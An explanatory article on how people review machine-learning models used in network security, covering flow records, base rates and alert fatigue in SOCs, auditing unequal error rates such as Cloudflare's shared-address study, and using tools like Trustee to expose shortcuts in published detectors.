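# Human review of AI models for network security: finding and correcting bias and vulnerabilities

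## Network-security models and the people who review them

A network-security model is a trained model that classifies or scores traffic, domain names, connections or alerts for signs of attack. Companies, universities and internet providers use these models because their networks carry far more traffic than people could read. Some of the models' errors are systematic, repeatedly affecting the same users or the same kind of traffic, sometimes in ways an attacker wants. Human review means finding those errors, judging them and correcting the model. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks, does much of this work.

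### From a connection to a decision

When a laptop in an office opens an encrypted connection to a server abroad, the two machines exchange packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header with addresses. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how these packets are turned into flow records. A probe or router on the path captures each packet and records its arrival time. Software then groups packets that have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. (A port is a number that identifies which program a packet is for.) Each group is called a flow and is in effect one conversation between two addresses. The software opens a record in a table called the flow cache when the first packet arrives, and updates the record's counts with each further packet.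 It exports the finished record when the machines close the connection or when no packet has arrived for perhaps 30 seconds.

The model takes the statistics in that record as its inputs, called features: how long the conversation lasted, how large the packets were, and how much time passed between them. The record usually omits the content, so the model assesses the conversation from these statistics. Older systems searched packets for known patterns, but encryption now hides most of what they searched, and port numbers reveal little about which application is running because so many use the same web protocols.

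Errors can enter the data before it reaches the model. On a busy network, operators may record only a fraction of the packets, and Pekár and colleagues warn that this lengthens the measured gaps between packets and can miss very short flows. A clock with millisecond resolution can record the same time for two packets that arrive 100 microseconds apart. A reviewer who examines the model but not how the data was measured can mistake these errors for user behaviour.

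The model turns the features into a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software raises an alert for every flow that scores above a threshold somebody has set, say 0.80. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (attacks that the model misses) but increases false positives (harmless activity that it flags). Raising it does the opposite. Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, and training data can't determine that.

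The alert then joins others in a central system that collects them from many tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. First-tier analysts perform triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or investigate it further. Second-tier analysts investigate the alerts that remain, and a third tier does forensic work and hunts for attacks that raised no alert. For the laptop, the first-tier analyst might check who owns it, what the server is and whether other machines have contacted the server. If the team stores the analyst's decision as a label, the next version of the model will train on it, so a hasty closure can affect the model's later decisions.

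### The main kinds of model

The laptop's flow went through an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic and raises an alert at signs of attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides these systems into signature detection and anomaly detection. In signature detection, people define patterns of bad behaviour in advance, and the software catches known attacks quickly but has trouble with new ones. In anomaly detection, the software builds a profile of normal behaviour for each user or machine and flags departures from it. This can expose a new attack or an employee who abuses legitimate access, but it also flags much that is merely unusual. Many current models are supervised classifiers, which engineers train on flows already labelled as attack or harmless.

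A computer normally looks up a server's domain name before connecting to it. A malicious-domain model estimates whether the domain is used for attacks from features such as the name's spelling, age and lookup history. Bot detection estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program. A visitor with a bad score may face a puzzle, a delay or a refusal, so false positives directly affect members of the public.

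Alert-triage models process alerts that other tools have already raised. Ndichu and colleagues sort these models by task into those that filter out alerts, those that rank them, those that join related alerts into one incident, and those that use language models to help analysts interpret a case. Filtering models need the closest scrutiny from reviewers because analysts never see the alerts that are removed, so they have no chance to notice a mistake.

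### Unequal errors, shortcuts and vulnerabilities

Reviewers of all these models look for much the same faults. One is that a model may make more mistakes for some groups of users, devices or traffic than for others. If a bot detector challenges 8% of visitors who use a screen reader and 1% of other visitors, the overall error rate will still be close to 1%, because few visitors use a screen reader.

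A model may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to separate the classes in the training data but fails on other networks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reports that the address play.google.com was among the top features of an Android malware detection model because the dataset combined apps from different sources. Here, bias means a systematic error that falls on a particular group or comes from unrepresentative training data, so it includes both unequal errors and shortcuts.

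A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker cause a wrong output or corrupt what the model learns. For example, Axelsson noted in 2000 that an attacker may be able to teach an anomaly detector that his own activity is normal, because the detector learns what is normal from what it observes.

One fault can be all of these at once. Suppose engineers train a classifier on harmless traffic from a head office and attack traffic from a laboratory, where every simulated attacker connects through a commercial VPN, a service that relays traffic through its own servers. VPN use separates attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly in those data, so the model learns to rely on it as a shortcut. On the live network, the people using such VPNs are travelling staff, and the model flags them far more often than their colleagues in the office. Meanwhile, an attacker on an ordinary home broadband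 line gets a low score. How a reviewer labels the fault affects the repair. If it first comes up as a complaint from travelling staff, the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold for VPN traffic, which ends the complaints but doesn't help detect the attacker on home broadband.

### When people review, and what they can stop

People can catch such a fault before release, at each alert, in periodic audits and after an incident. Before release, engineers test the model on labelled traffic. They know the right answers and have time to spend a day on one odd feature, but the traffic is old and often comes from another network. Arp and colleagues list testing only in the laboratory as one of ten common pitfalls, and they found these pitfalls to be widespread in a review of 30 leading security papers.

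An analyst reviewing an alert judges a single case and sees only what the model flagged, so this work teaches the analyst about false positives but not about attacks that scored below the threshold. Periodic audits can cover that gap if the auditors also sample traffic that raised no alert. Audits should also compare error rates between groups and look for drift, a change in traffic or attacks after training that makes the model's errors more frequent, because neither unequal error rates nor drift can be seen in a single alert. After an incident, investigators may have a confirmed false negative, which is rare, and can trace it back by checking whether a flow record existed, what score the model gave it, and whether an analyst closed the alert.

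*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security. To validate AI verdicts on alerts, 57% require a person to review every verdict before the alert is closed, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 32% test verdicts against labelled data or staged attacks. 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. The answers overlap, so many teams evidently combine methods.

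Forms of review also differ in whether the system acts before a person decides. When people approve each action, the system waits for their approval, but when they supervise it, the system acts at once and they can stop or reverse the action. Slow approval lets an attack continue, and slow supervision leaves a wrongly blocked user cut off. Supervisors must therefore learn of an action in time and have both the authority and the means to undo it.

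Speed is the main argument for supervision. Kohgadai puts the average wait before an analyst picks up an alert at 55 minutes, with a median of 23, and cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they enter. Most teams still give the software little freedom. In the same survey, 44% let AI recommend actions that a person then carries out, and 13% restrict it to reading and triage. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions alone, and 13% extend that to medium-risk ones. This choice matters more as vendors offer language-model agents that conduct whole investigations. Nobody reported full autonomy without supervision. Approval can also become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict and discount evidence against it.

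### Why most alerts are false

The amount of review work depends mainly on the base rate, the share of all examined events that are attacks. A network might have 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are attacks. Even a model that flags 99% of the attacks (its recall) and only 0.1% of the harmless flows (its false-positive rate) would flag about 10,000 harmless flows a day along with 99 attacks.

The model catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of 9,999,900 harmless flows, about 10,000. Precision, the share of flagged events that are attacks, is therefore 99 out of roughly 10,099, or about 1%. If an analyst spends three minutes on each alert, the day's alerts take about 505 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts. In general form, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

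precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is 0.00001, so the first term is tiny and the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Perfect recall would add one true alert and leave precision at about 1%. A false-positive rate ten times lower would cut the load to about 1,100 alerts and 55 hours, with precision near 9%. For half of all alerts to be true, the model could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless flows.

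Axelsson imagined a small site that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day (log entries of what its computers do) and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, only about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to 58%. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% lowers it to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so he inferred how they would respond from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested to him that most people will have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

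The calculation treats every flow as a separate decision, which overstates the work where alerts cluster. One misconfigured printer may cause hundreds of false alerts, and an analyst can dismiss them together. Axelsson acknowledges that his assumptions fit anomaly detection less well, because someone who uses a stolen account may leave traces in more than one event. However, Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from a single large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, a hundred times worse than the example above. They also report that analysts cope with such queues by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, or relying on the tool's severity score, which leaves the decision to the software they are supposed to check.

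### Alert load and AI use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent figures on alert load come from companies that sell products meant to reduce it. Prophet Security, whose platform investigates alerts autonomously, says that an outside firm, ViB, ran its 2026 survey (Prophet Security, 2026). The company had surveyed nearly 300 people a year earlier, according to *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025). Vectra AI, which sells network threat detection, surveyed 1,450 people for a study summarised in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026). Crogl, which sells a platform of AI agents for security operations, published *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), based on a survey of 649 practitioners in North America by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. *Security leaders are embracing AI in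 the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) draws on a survey by Dropzone AI, which also sells AI for SOCs.

| Survey | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2025 (Kohgadai) | mean 960 | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 (Kohgadai) | mean near 1,000, median about 100 | 28% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 (TechIntelPro) | mean 2,992 | 63% |
| Ponemon Institute for Crogl, 2026 (Crogl) | mean 4,330 | 63% |
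| Dropzone AI, 2026 (Kelly) | – | 55% |

The averages are a poor guide to an ordinary SOC. In Prophet Security's 2026 data, a few very large organisations pull the mean up to about ten times the median. Even a queue of 100 is a lot of work. The same respondents reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, so the three minutes in the worked example allow only a first look. Investigating all 100 thoroughly would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, and 35% of the SOCs have fewer than ten full-time analysts.

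Figures for the share of alerts that nobody investigates are even less reliable. One survey counts alerts that remain "unaddressed", another counts those that nobody investigated or validated, and every sponsor benefits from a high number. Prophet Security's figure fell from 40% to 28%, but both samples were small, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Its question about consequences is more informative, with 60% of respondents saying that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material. And 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. Switching off a rule reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and the missed attacks don't appear in alert counts.

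*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It attributes both figures to the institute's own 2025 survey, but the report of that survey, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), contains neither.

The annual SANS surveys are the most useful source on AI use, though SANS sells security training and so has an interest in findings about skill. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), sponsored by the security company Horizon3.ai, draws on responses from 444 practitioners. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. In the previous year's survey, 40% used such tools outside defined operations, and respondents ranked two of the three AI technologies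 at the bottom for satisfaction. Vendors' figures vary with the question. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% run AI in the SOC, and in Dropzone AI's, 39% have it in full production. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) puts the figure at 57% of organisations with a SOC in the Ponemon study. Roughly two in five SOCs therefore seem to run AI as an established part of their work. In many others, according to Crowley, analysts use it individually and without systematic validation, which leaves the person who requested the output as the only check on it.

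## Finding errors that fall on some users more than others

Suppose people who visit a website on their phones complain that it keeps blocking them. The model or a rule someone set up around it may be at fault. There may also be no fault, and phone users may complain most only because most visitors use phones. To find out, a reviewer has to compare the system's error rate for phone users with its error rate for everyone else.

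### Comparing error rates between groups

The reviewer should define the groups before looking at any results. Traffic can be grouped by browser, country, device or type of network, but a reviewer who keeps trying new groupings will eventually find a gap. Even where no real difference exists, about one comparison in 20 will look significant at the usual 95% level.

Each group then needs a sample of traffic with trustworthy labels that don't come from the model. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), which presents rules for catching bots whose browser details contradict each other, shows one way to get such labels. The researchers gave a private link to students at their university, so they could be confident that its visitors were people. The rules passed 96.84% of the 2,206 requests, leaving about 70 false positives. The researchers thought these probably came from students trying out tools that disguise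 a browser. They ruled out a larger test on ordinary traffic because they couldn't have been sure which visitors were human. Students at one university are a single group, so a comparison would need a similar panel from each of the other groups.

Once the labels are available, the reviewer compares missed attacks and wrongful blocks across groups. A common standard is equalized odds, which *FairBalance* (2021) defines as the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. *Illuminating the Unseen* (2024), an audit of eight algorithms that detect depression, compares false negatives only among people who have the condition and false positives only among people who don't. A security reviewer can do the same with attacks and legitimate requests. If the two kinds of error are pooled, a group with many wrongful blocks and few missed attacks can look the same as a group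 with the opposite problem.

Chance also produces gaps, so the reviewer puts an interval on the ratio. Suppose a system wrongly blocks 20 of 10,000 legitimate requests from one group and 60 of 10,000 from another. The rates are 0.2% and 0.6%, and their ratio is 3. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/20 − 1/10,000 + 1/60 − 1/10,000) ≈ 0.258

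The logarithm of 3 is about 1.099. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.258 gives 0.593 and 1.604, and converting these back to ratios gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 5.0. Equal treatment would mean a ratio of 1, which lies well outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation. With samples a tenth of the size, 2 and 6 wrongful blocks in 1,000 requests would give the same ratio of 3, but the interval would run from 0.6 to about 15.

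A few cases can decide the result even in a large sample. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Google, describes a fingerprint-matching test in which one product's error rates differed between black and white subjects. The gap would have disappeared if 13 of the 9,112 white subjects had scored above the threshold instead of below it.

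The formula also assumes that every request is independent. If one person with a faulty browser extension made 40 of the 60 blocked requests, the sample contains far less evidence than it seems, and the reviewer should count people or addresses instead. False negative rates are even harder to compare because attacks are rare. If a model misses 5 of 50 known attacks in one group and 10 of 50 in another, the ratio is 2, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 5.4.

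Such an audit covers only one period. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) proposes small programs that run alongside a deployed model and alert people once there is enough evidence of unfair behaviour. The paper mainly covers decisions such as loans and job applications. A network team could use the same idea only if it kept obtaining new labels for every group.

### Cloudflare's study of shared addresses

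The most detailed public case comes from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other organisations' websites. It concerns people who share an internet address with strangers, usually without knowing it.

If a security system treats each IP address as one person, it may penalise everyone who shares an address for what one of them does. IPv4, the older and still widely used form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers responded with carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address. In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed argued in *One IP address, many users* that this could disadvantage people in poorer countries. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses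 decades ago, while Africa and South Asia now have the most users per address.

Nothing in a web request shows that it came through CGNAT, so the researchers first had to build a set of labelled addresses. They used more than 9,000 volunteer-hosted measurement devices to trace the route from a device to its own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for CGNAT, the provider was probably sharing addresses. They also searched the names that providers give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat", and checked customer and market reports to confirm that those providers used CGNAT. For VPNs and similar relay services called proxies, they consulted public directories and subscribed to several services. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of workshop slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, lists 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy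 addresses, and 878,560 addresses that were not shared on a large scale.

The team then trained a classifier on the behaviour of each address and of its block of 256 neighbours. The classifier relied mainly on the diversity of the traffic, because thousands of people use many different browsers and visit unrelated websites, whereas a single scanning program may send as many requests that all look alike. It was right for 98% of the test addresses, none of which came from a block in the training data, and for 96% in a separate check that included data from a mobile provider. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it misclassified as CGNAT.

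The researchers used these classifications to compare how Cloudflare's systems treated the addresses. Its bot-detection model scores every request, and the median share of requests labelled as bots was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was lower for CGNAT, at 7% against 13.1%, because some of the other addresses carried only bot traffic. Yet CGNAT addresses hit rate limits, which restrict how many requests a source may make in a given time, three times as often as the other addresses.

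### Whether the score or the rule was unfair

The gap probably comes from the control that acts on the address. The learned score doesn't explain it, since it labelled no more of the CGNAT traffic as bots than of other traffic. Suppose a website's owner allows 100 requests a minute from each address, expecting one visitor per address. If 200 people sharing an address each make one request a minute, together they exceed the limit although none has done anything unusual. Giotsas and Fayed also attribute the gap to sharing, which makes legitimate traffic more likely to trigger the bot and firewall rules that Cloudflare's customers set. Retraining the bot model wouldn't change those rules.

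The study is weaker evidence that the score itself is fair. It compares how much traffic the model flagged in each group, but doesn't establish how much of that traffic was flagged wrongly. Suppose bots send 2% of the requests from shared addresses and 4% of the rest, and the model catches every bot. If it flags nearly the same share of each group, 4.8% and 4.7%, it wrongly flags 2.9% of the legitimate requests from shared addresses, about four times the 0.7% it wrongly flags from other addresses.

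The threefold figure needs similar care because it describes addresses, and Giotsas and colleagues report that CGNAT addresses also generate proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. A given request could therefore be no more likely to meet a limit behind CGNAT, even though each limit affects far more people. The researchers published no counts from which to calculate a confidence interval. Cloudflare was also studying its own system, and the result favours the model it sells over the rules its customers write.

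Cloudflare had recognised the problem by 2021, when it announced in *Multi-User IP Address Detection* that it would raise rate-limit thresholds for shared addresses by a conservative factor and give its bot model information about address sharing. In 2025, Giotsas and Fayed wrote that the company was using the new classifier to improve its security products and working with customers on their settings. They gave no before-and-after figures, so it isn't known how much these measures have helped.

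Other research supports the mechanism, though it doesn't test the threefold figure. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists, which list addresses that have sent spam or attacks. More than half contained addresses shared by several people, and a single listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users for up to 44 days. The paper also describes a user who kept getting CAPTCHAs (puzzles for suspected bots) because someone else behind the same address was sending spam. *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), published by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports a survey of 65 network operators. Of these, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly, and 56% blamed address sharing for inaccuracies in the lists.

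Researchers at Akamai, a Cloudflare competitor, and at several universities have since measured sharing differently, using only the number of requests each address made per hour (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*). One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. The researchers classed an address as massively shared if its strongest cycle lasted 24 hours and three simple waves could reproduce most of its pattern. In tests on one American provider, combined traffic from 75 subscribers was consistently smooth enough to qualify. Depending on the country, 1–3% of active addresses met the test and sent 25–54% of all IPv4 traffic. A badly chosen rule for these addresses can therefore affect a large part of the public.

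The link with poorer countries is less certain. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found that 5% of client addresses sent 55% of non-abusive web requests to Cloudflare, but that a country's historical shortage of addresses didn't reliably predict how concentrated its traffic was. The two studies share an author, Fayed, but measure different things, since a country can have many shared addresses without most of its traffic passing through a few of them. Knowing the country is a poor substitute for finding out whether an address is shared.

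Some unequal treatment doesn't involve a model. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) tested websites from inside and outside Africa and found 13 that were unavailable in Africa because the sites' own servers blocked visitors from there. Reviewers who audited only the bot scores would have missed this, so they should also test the whole service from where its users are.

### Rare attacks behind a high accuracy figure

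Errors can also be concentrated on one kind of attack, protocol or device. Overall accuracy hides this, just as it hides errors that affect small groups of users. Reviewers can find these errors by calculating recall for each class. Recall is the share of that class the model judges correctly. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Traffic in the test set | Flows | Judged correctly | Recall |
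|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95,000 | 94,905 | 99.9% |
| Flooding a server with requests | 4,500 | 4,455 | 99% |
| Scanning for open ports | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Smuggling data out in domain-name lookups | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The model's accuracy is 99.73% and it flags 96.5% of all attacks, yet it misses nine out of ten attempts to smuggle data out. If it also missed the ten attempts it now catches, its accuracy would fall only to 99.72%. The average of the four recalls, about 75%, is a better warning, but only the individual recalls show where the problem is.

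Detection rates for small classes need confidence intervals too. Ten detections out of 100 give a range of roughly 6% to 17%, which is enough to call the result a failure. One detection out of five gives a range of about 4% to 62%, so it is sensible to collect more examples.

The same table can have a row for each protocol or device. A hospital might find that its model works well on office laptops but repeatedly flags infusion pumps, which make up a tiny part of the traffic. Mistaking one type of attack for another can also matter. *IoT-KEEPER* (2018), which describes a system that restricts household devices' network access, reports results by attack type and notes that the system may mistake fuzzing (sending malformed data to find flaws) for scanning. Such mistakes can lead to the wrong restriction, because the system may limit a scanning device to its own cloud service but completely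 cut off a device that steals data.

A detection rate averaged over all bots can hide poor detection on particular browsers. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation of commercial anti-bot services in which more than 75% of protected sites blocked basic bots, but bots using less common browsers, such as Safari or mobile Chrome, got past up to 82% of them.

### How little research compares groups of users

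In research on intrusion detection, "bias" usually refers to something like the rare-attack problem. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort 6,520 papers by topic. In the cybersecurity papers, bias meant either a distortion in the data, such as too few examples of some attacks, or a model setting that engineers can tune to improve detection. Neither meaning covers users who are wrongly blocked more often than others.

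Little work addresses that problem. Kleidermacher and colleagues note that malware infection rates vary widely between regions and groups of users, but that little research has examined whether biased training data contributes to this. *Bias and Data Privacy Challenges in AI Driven Network Security* reports unequal false positives and false negatives across user groups, but its data are synthetic, so the result depends on how they were generated. Very few peer-reviewed studies, if any, compare verified error rates between groups of users on a deployed intrusion or bot detector. The Cloudflare study comes closest, but it compares how often systems acted on each group and does not verify whether those actions were errors.

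### Missing groups and missing labels

Flow records don't show a person's income, disability or nationality, so reviewers have to use substitutes such as browser settings or network type, which put some people in the wrong group. If a tenth of each sample in the earlier example really belonged to the other group, the measured rates would be 0.24% and 0.56%, and the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2.3. An audit based on a poor substitute therefore tends to understate a real difference.

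Labels are often missing exactly where the reviewer needs them. Cloudflare described a measure called the challenge solve rate, the share of challenged requests for which the visitor solved the puzzle and so presumably was human. It exists only for requests that the system challenged. It can show that many of the challenged visitors were people, but it provides no information about bots that passed unchallenged, and it counts a person who gives up on the puzzle as a bot. To estimate either error rate properly, the reviewer also needs a random sample of the traffic that raised no suspicion. (The same gap causes trouble when engineers retrain a model on its reviewed alerts.)

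The system under review can also distort the data before reviewers see them. Habib and colleagues used Cloudflare's own bot detector to remove automated requests from their dataset. This was reasonable for studying address sharing, but the data would be useless for auditing the detector because they exclude requests from people it mistook for bots.

### When attack rates really differ

Even with perfect labels and equal error rates, a model's flags can be less reliable for one group than another if attacks make up a different share of each group's requests. Suppose a model flags 90% of attacks and 1% of legitimate requests in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. In 10,000 requests from the first group, 1,000 are attacks, and the model flags 900 of them along with 90 legitimate requests. In 10,000 from the second, only 100 are attacks, and it flags 90 of them along with 99 legitimate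 requests. Precision is 91% in the first group and 48% in the second, where more than half of the flagged requests are harmless.

Setting a different threshold for each group could bring the two precisions closer, but the error rates would then no longer match. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) restates a known result that, when base rates differ, no model can equalise false-positive rates, false-negative rates and calibration all at once, where calibration means that a score of, say, 0.8 implies the same probability of an attack in every group. A perfect model would be an exception. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024), a study of content moderation, finds a similar conflict between equal error rates and equal accuracy. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most for each decision. When the harm is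 a wrongful block, the false-positive rate is the natural choice, because it measures how often legitimate users are blocked.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates aren't sufficient evidence of an unfair procedure, because a group's rate doesn't properly measure the risk that each member bears. A group with many borderline cases can have a high rate even if the system applies the same standard to everybody. This is a good reason to look for the cause of a gap before calling it discrimination. However, the paper leaves room for complaints from people who face an unfair threshold, as people behind a shared address do. A limit of 100 requests a minute per address allows a single user 100 requests, but allows 200 users sharing an address an average of half a request each.

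Differences in recorded attack rates can also come from the monitoring itself. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* shows that, under a common threshold, a group the system screens more heavily gets disproportionately more false alerts. Suppose a system raises an alert after five matches with suspicious patterns, and coincidental matches follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. If members of one group average one coincidental match each, about 0.4% of them trigger a false alert. If members of another average two, about 5.3% do, roughly 14 times the rate. A reviewer should therefore record how often the system examined each group as well as how often it raised an alert. Because the result assumes a common threshold, a higher threshold for shared addresses remains a possible remedy.

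### The privacy cost of group data

Better data on groups would solve some of these problems, but a company that records its visitors' disabilities or ethnicity to check its bot detector creates a sensitive database that could leak or be used for other purposes. Small groups are the most difficult to check because their members are the easiest to identify and their samples give the least precise estimates. Habib and colleagues left out 48 countries with too few addresses or browsers in their sample, partly to protect users' privacy. Those countries accounted for only 0.2% of requests, so leaving them out barely changed the overall results, but the study can't show how address sharing affects people there.

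A reviewer can answer some questions with much less information. Hsu and colleagues identified shared addresses from hourly counts alone, without knowing what anyone had visited or on which device. They also mention a proposed internet standard from May 2026 that would let network operators declare which of their addresses are shared, although it isn't clear how many operators will adopt it. Neither method would reveal whether a puzzle shuts out people who use screen readers. To find out, a company could recruit volunteers who use screen readers and count how often its website turns them away.

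## Reading what a model has learned

Comparing error rates shows which users or kinds of traffic a model gets wrong, but usually not why. To learn why, a reviewer has to find out which features the model relies on and decide whether they have anything to do with attacks. A high test score doesn't show that they do, because researchers usually take the training and test data from the same recording, and a shortcut that works on the training data will also work on the test data.

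Shortcuts, or spurious correlations, are one of ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list. Two others arise when researchers collect the data: the sample may not resemble real traffic, and the labels may be wrong. While building the model, researchers may use information that wouldn't be available in practice, or tune its settings on the test data. In the evaluation, they may omit a simple method for comparison, choose a measure that hides failures, or ignore the base rate. The remaining pitfalls are testing only in the laboratory and assuming an unrealistic attacker. A careful reader can spot many of these in a test plan, but finding shortcuts and wrong labels requires examining the model and the data.

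### One decision or the whole model

An explanation method shows which inputs or rules led a model to its output. A local explanation covers one decision. To explain why a model flagged a flow, the method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the flow, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores. The features with the largest weights most influenced the model's decisions about flows like this one.

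SHAP, another common method, divides the score among the features. Suppose a model's average score is 0.10 and it gives one flow 0.80. Knowing only the flow's port number would raise the expected score to 0.30, and knowing only its packet size would raise it to 0.70. The port adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.15. Packet size adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the flow's score and the average score.

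A global explanation approximates a whole model with something a person can read, often a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. An analyst closing one alert needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A reviewer looking for shortcuts needs to know what rule the model applies and to how much of the traffic, and a few local explanations may not show either. If a shortcut decides 5% of a model's cases, a reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen local explanations has about a 36% chance of seeing none of those cases.

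### How Trustee copies a model as a tree

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presented Trustee, a tool that produces such trees. It needs only a model it can query and some data, preferably the model's training data. The researchers suggest starting with the settings below.

1. Trustee runs every flow through the model and records the model's answers, which replace the original labels from here on.
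2. It draws a random 30% of these flows, sets some aside for testing, and trains a decision tree on the rest.
3. It finds the test flows on which the tree and the model differ, and adds them to the data again with the model's answers. Later trees are therefore more likely to train on the difficult cases.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 50 trees, and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's answers.
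5. It prunes this tree to the ten branches that classify the most flows.
6. It repeats the process ten times and, from the ten pruned trees, chooses the one that agrees most with the others on average.

Fidelity measures how well a tree reproduces the model. For a model that sorts flows into classes, it is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the model's answers standing in for the truth:

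fidelity = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the model flags 100 flows and the tree flags 95 of them plus five others, the tree's precision and recall against the model are both 95%, so its fidelity for the flagged class is 0.95. Fidelity would still be 0.95 if all the flagged flows were harmless, because it measures how closely the tree matches the model. A reviewer wants the tree to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

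Agreement is the share of inputs on which two trees give the same answer. Trustee needs this second measure because each tree comes from a different random sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the tool 50 times without step 6, most trees largely agreed, but a few agreed with the others on an average of only about 80% of inputs. A reviewer given one of those few could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

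Pruning makes the tree readable. One model's unpruned tree had 899 nodes (questions and final answers), too many for a person to make sense of. Pruning it to three branches made it fit on part of a page but left out the model's rarer decisions.

Trustee then generates a trust report, which contains the pruned tree and the share of flows that follows each branch. The report also shows how the model performs when engineers remove the most important feature and retrain it, and how each feature's values are distributed. Reviewers should be suspicious if very few features are enough to classify the traffic, if accuracy barely falls without the most important feature, or if the values look as if they were produced in a laboratory. None of these signs proves a fault. A tree may use only two features because the problem is easy and doesn't require machine learning.

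### Published models that failed a second test

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data were available, and then tested the suspicions that the trees raised.

| Model | What it relied on | Original F1 | Later test | F1 in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detector | Position of header bytes | 0.955 | First 128 bytes altered | 0.398 |
| Random forest, Heartbleed class | Connections left open | 1.000 | 1,000 new attacks | 0.000 |
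| nPrintML intrusion detector | Packet time-to-live | 0.999 | Campus traffic | 0.282 |

The VPN detector is a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of a session. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's tree reproduced all the network's decisions on the test cases by checking just three bytes, the most important of which was byte 49. The researchers had to open the files to learn what that byte meant. The ordinary traffic always began with an Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses of machines on the local network, but about 90% of the VPN traffic had no such header. Byte 49 was therefore part of a hardware address in the ordinary traffic and the code for the transport protocol in most of the VPN traffic, so the network had learned to tell two recording formats apart.

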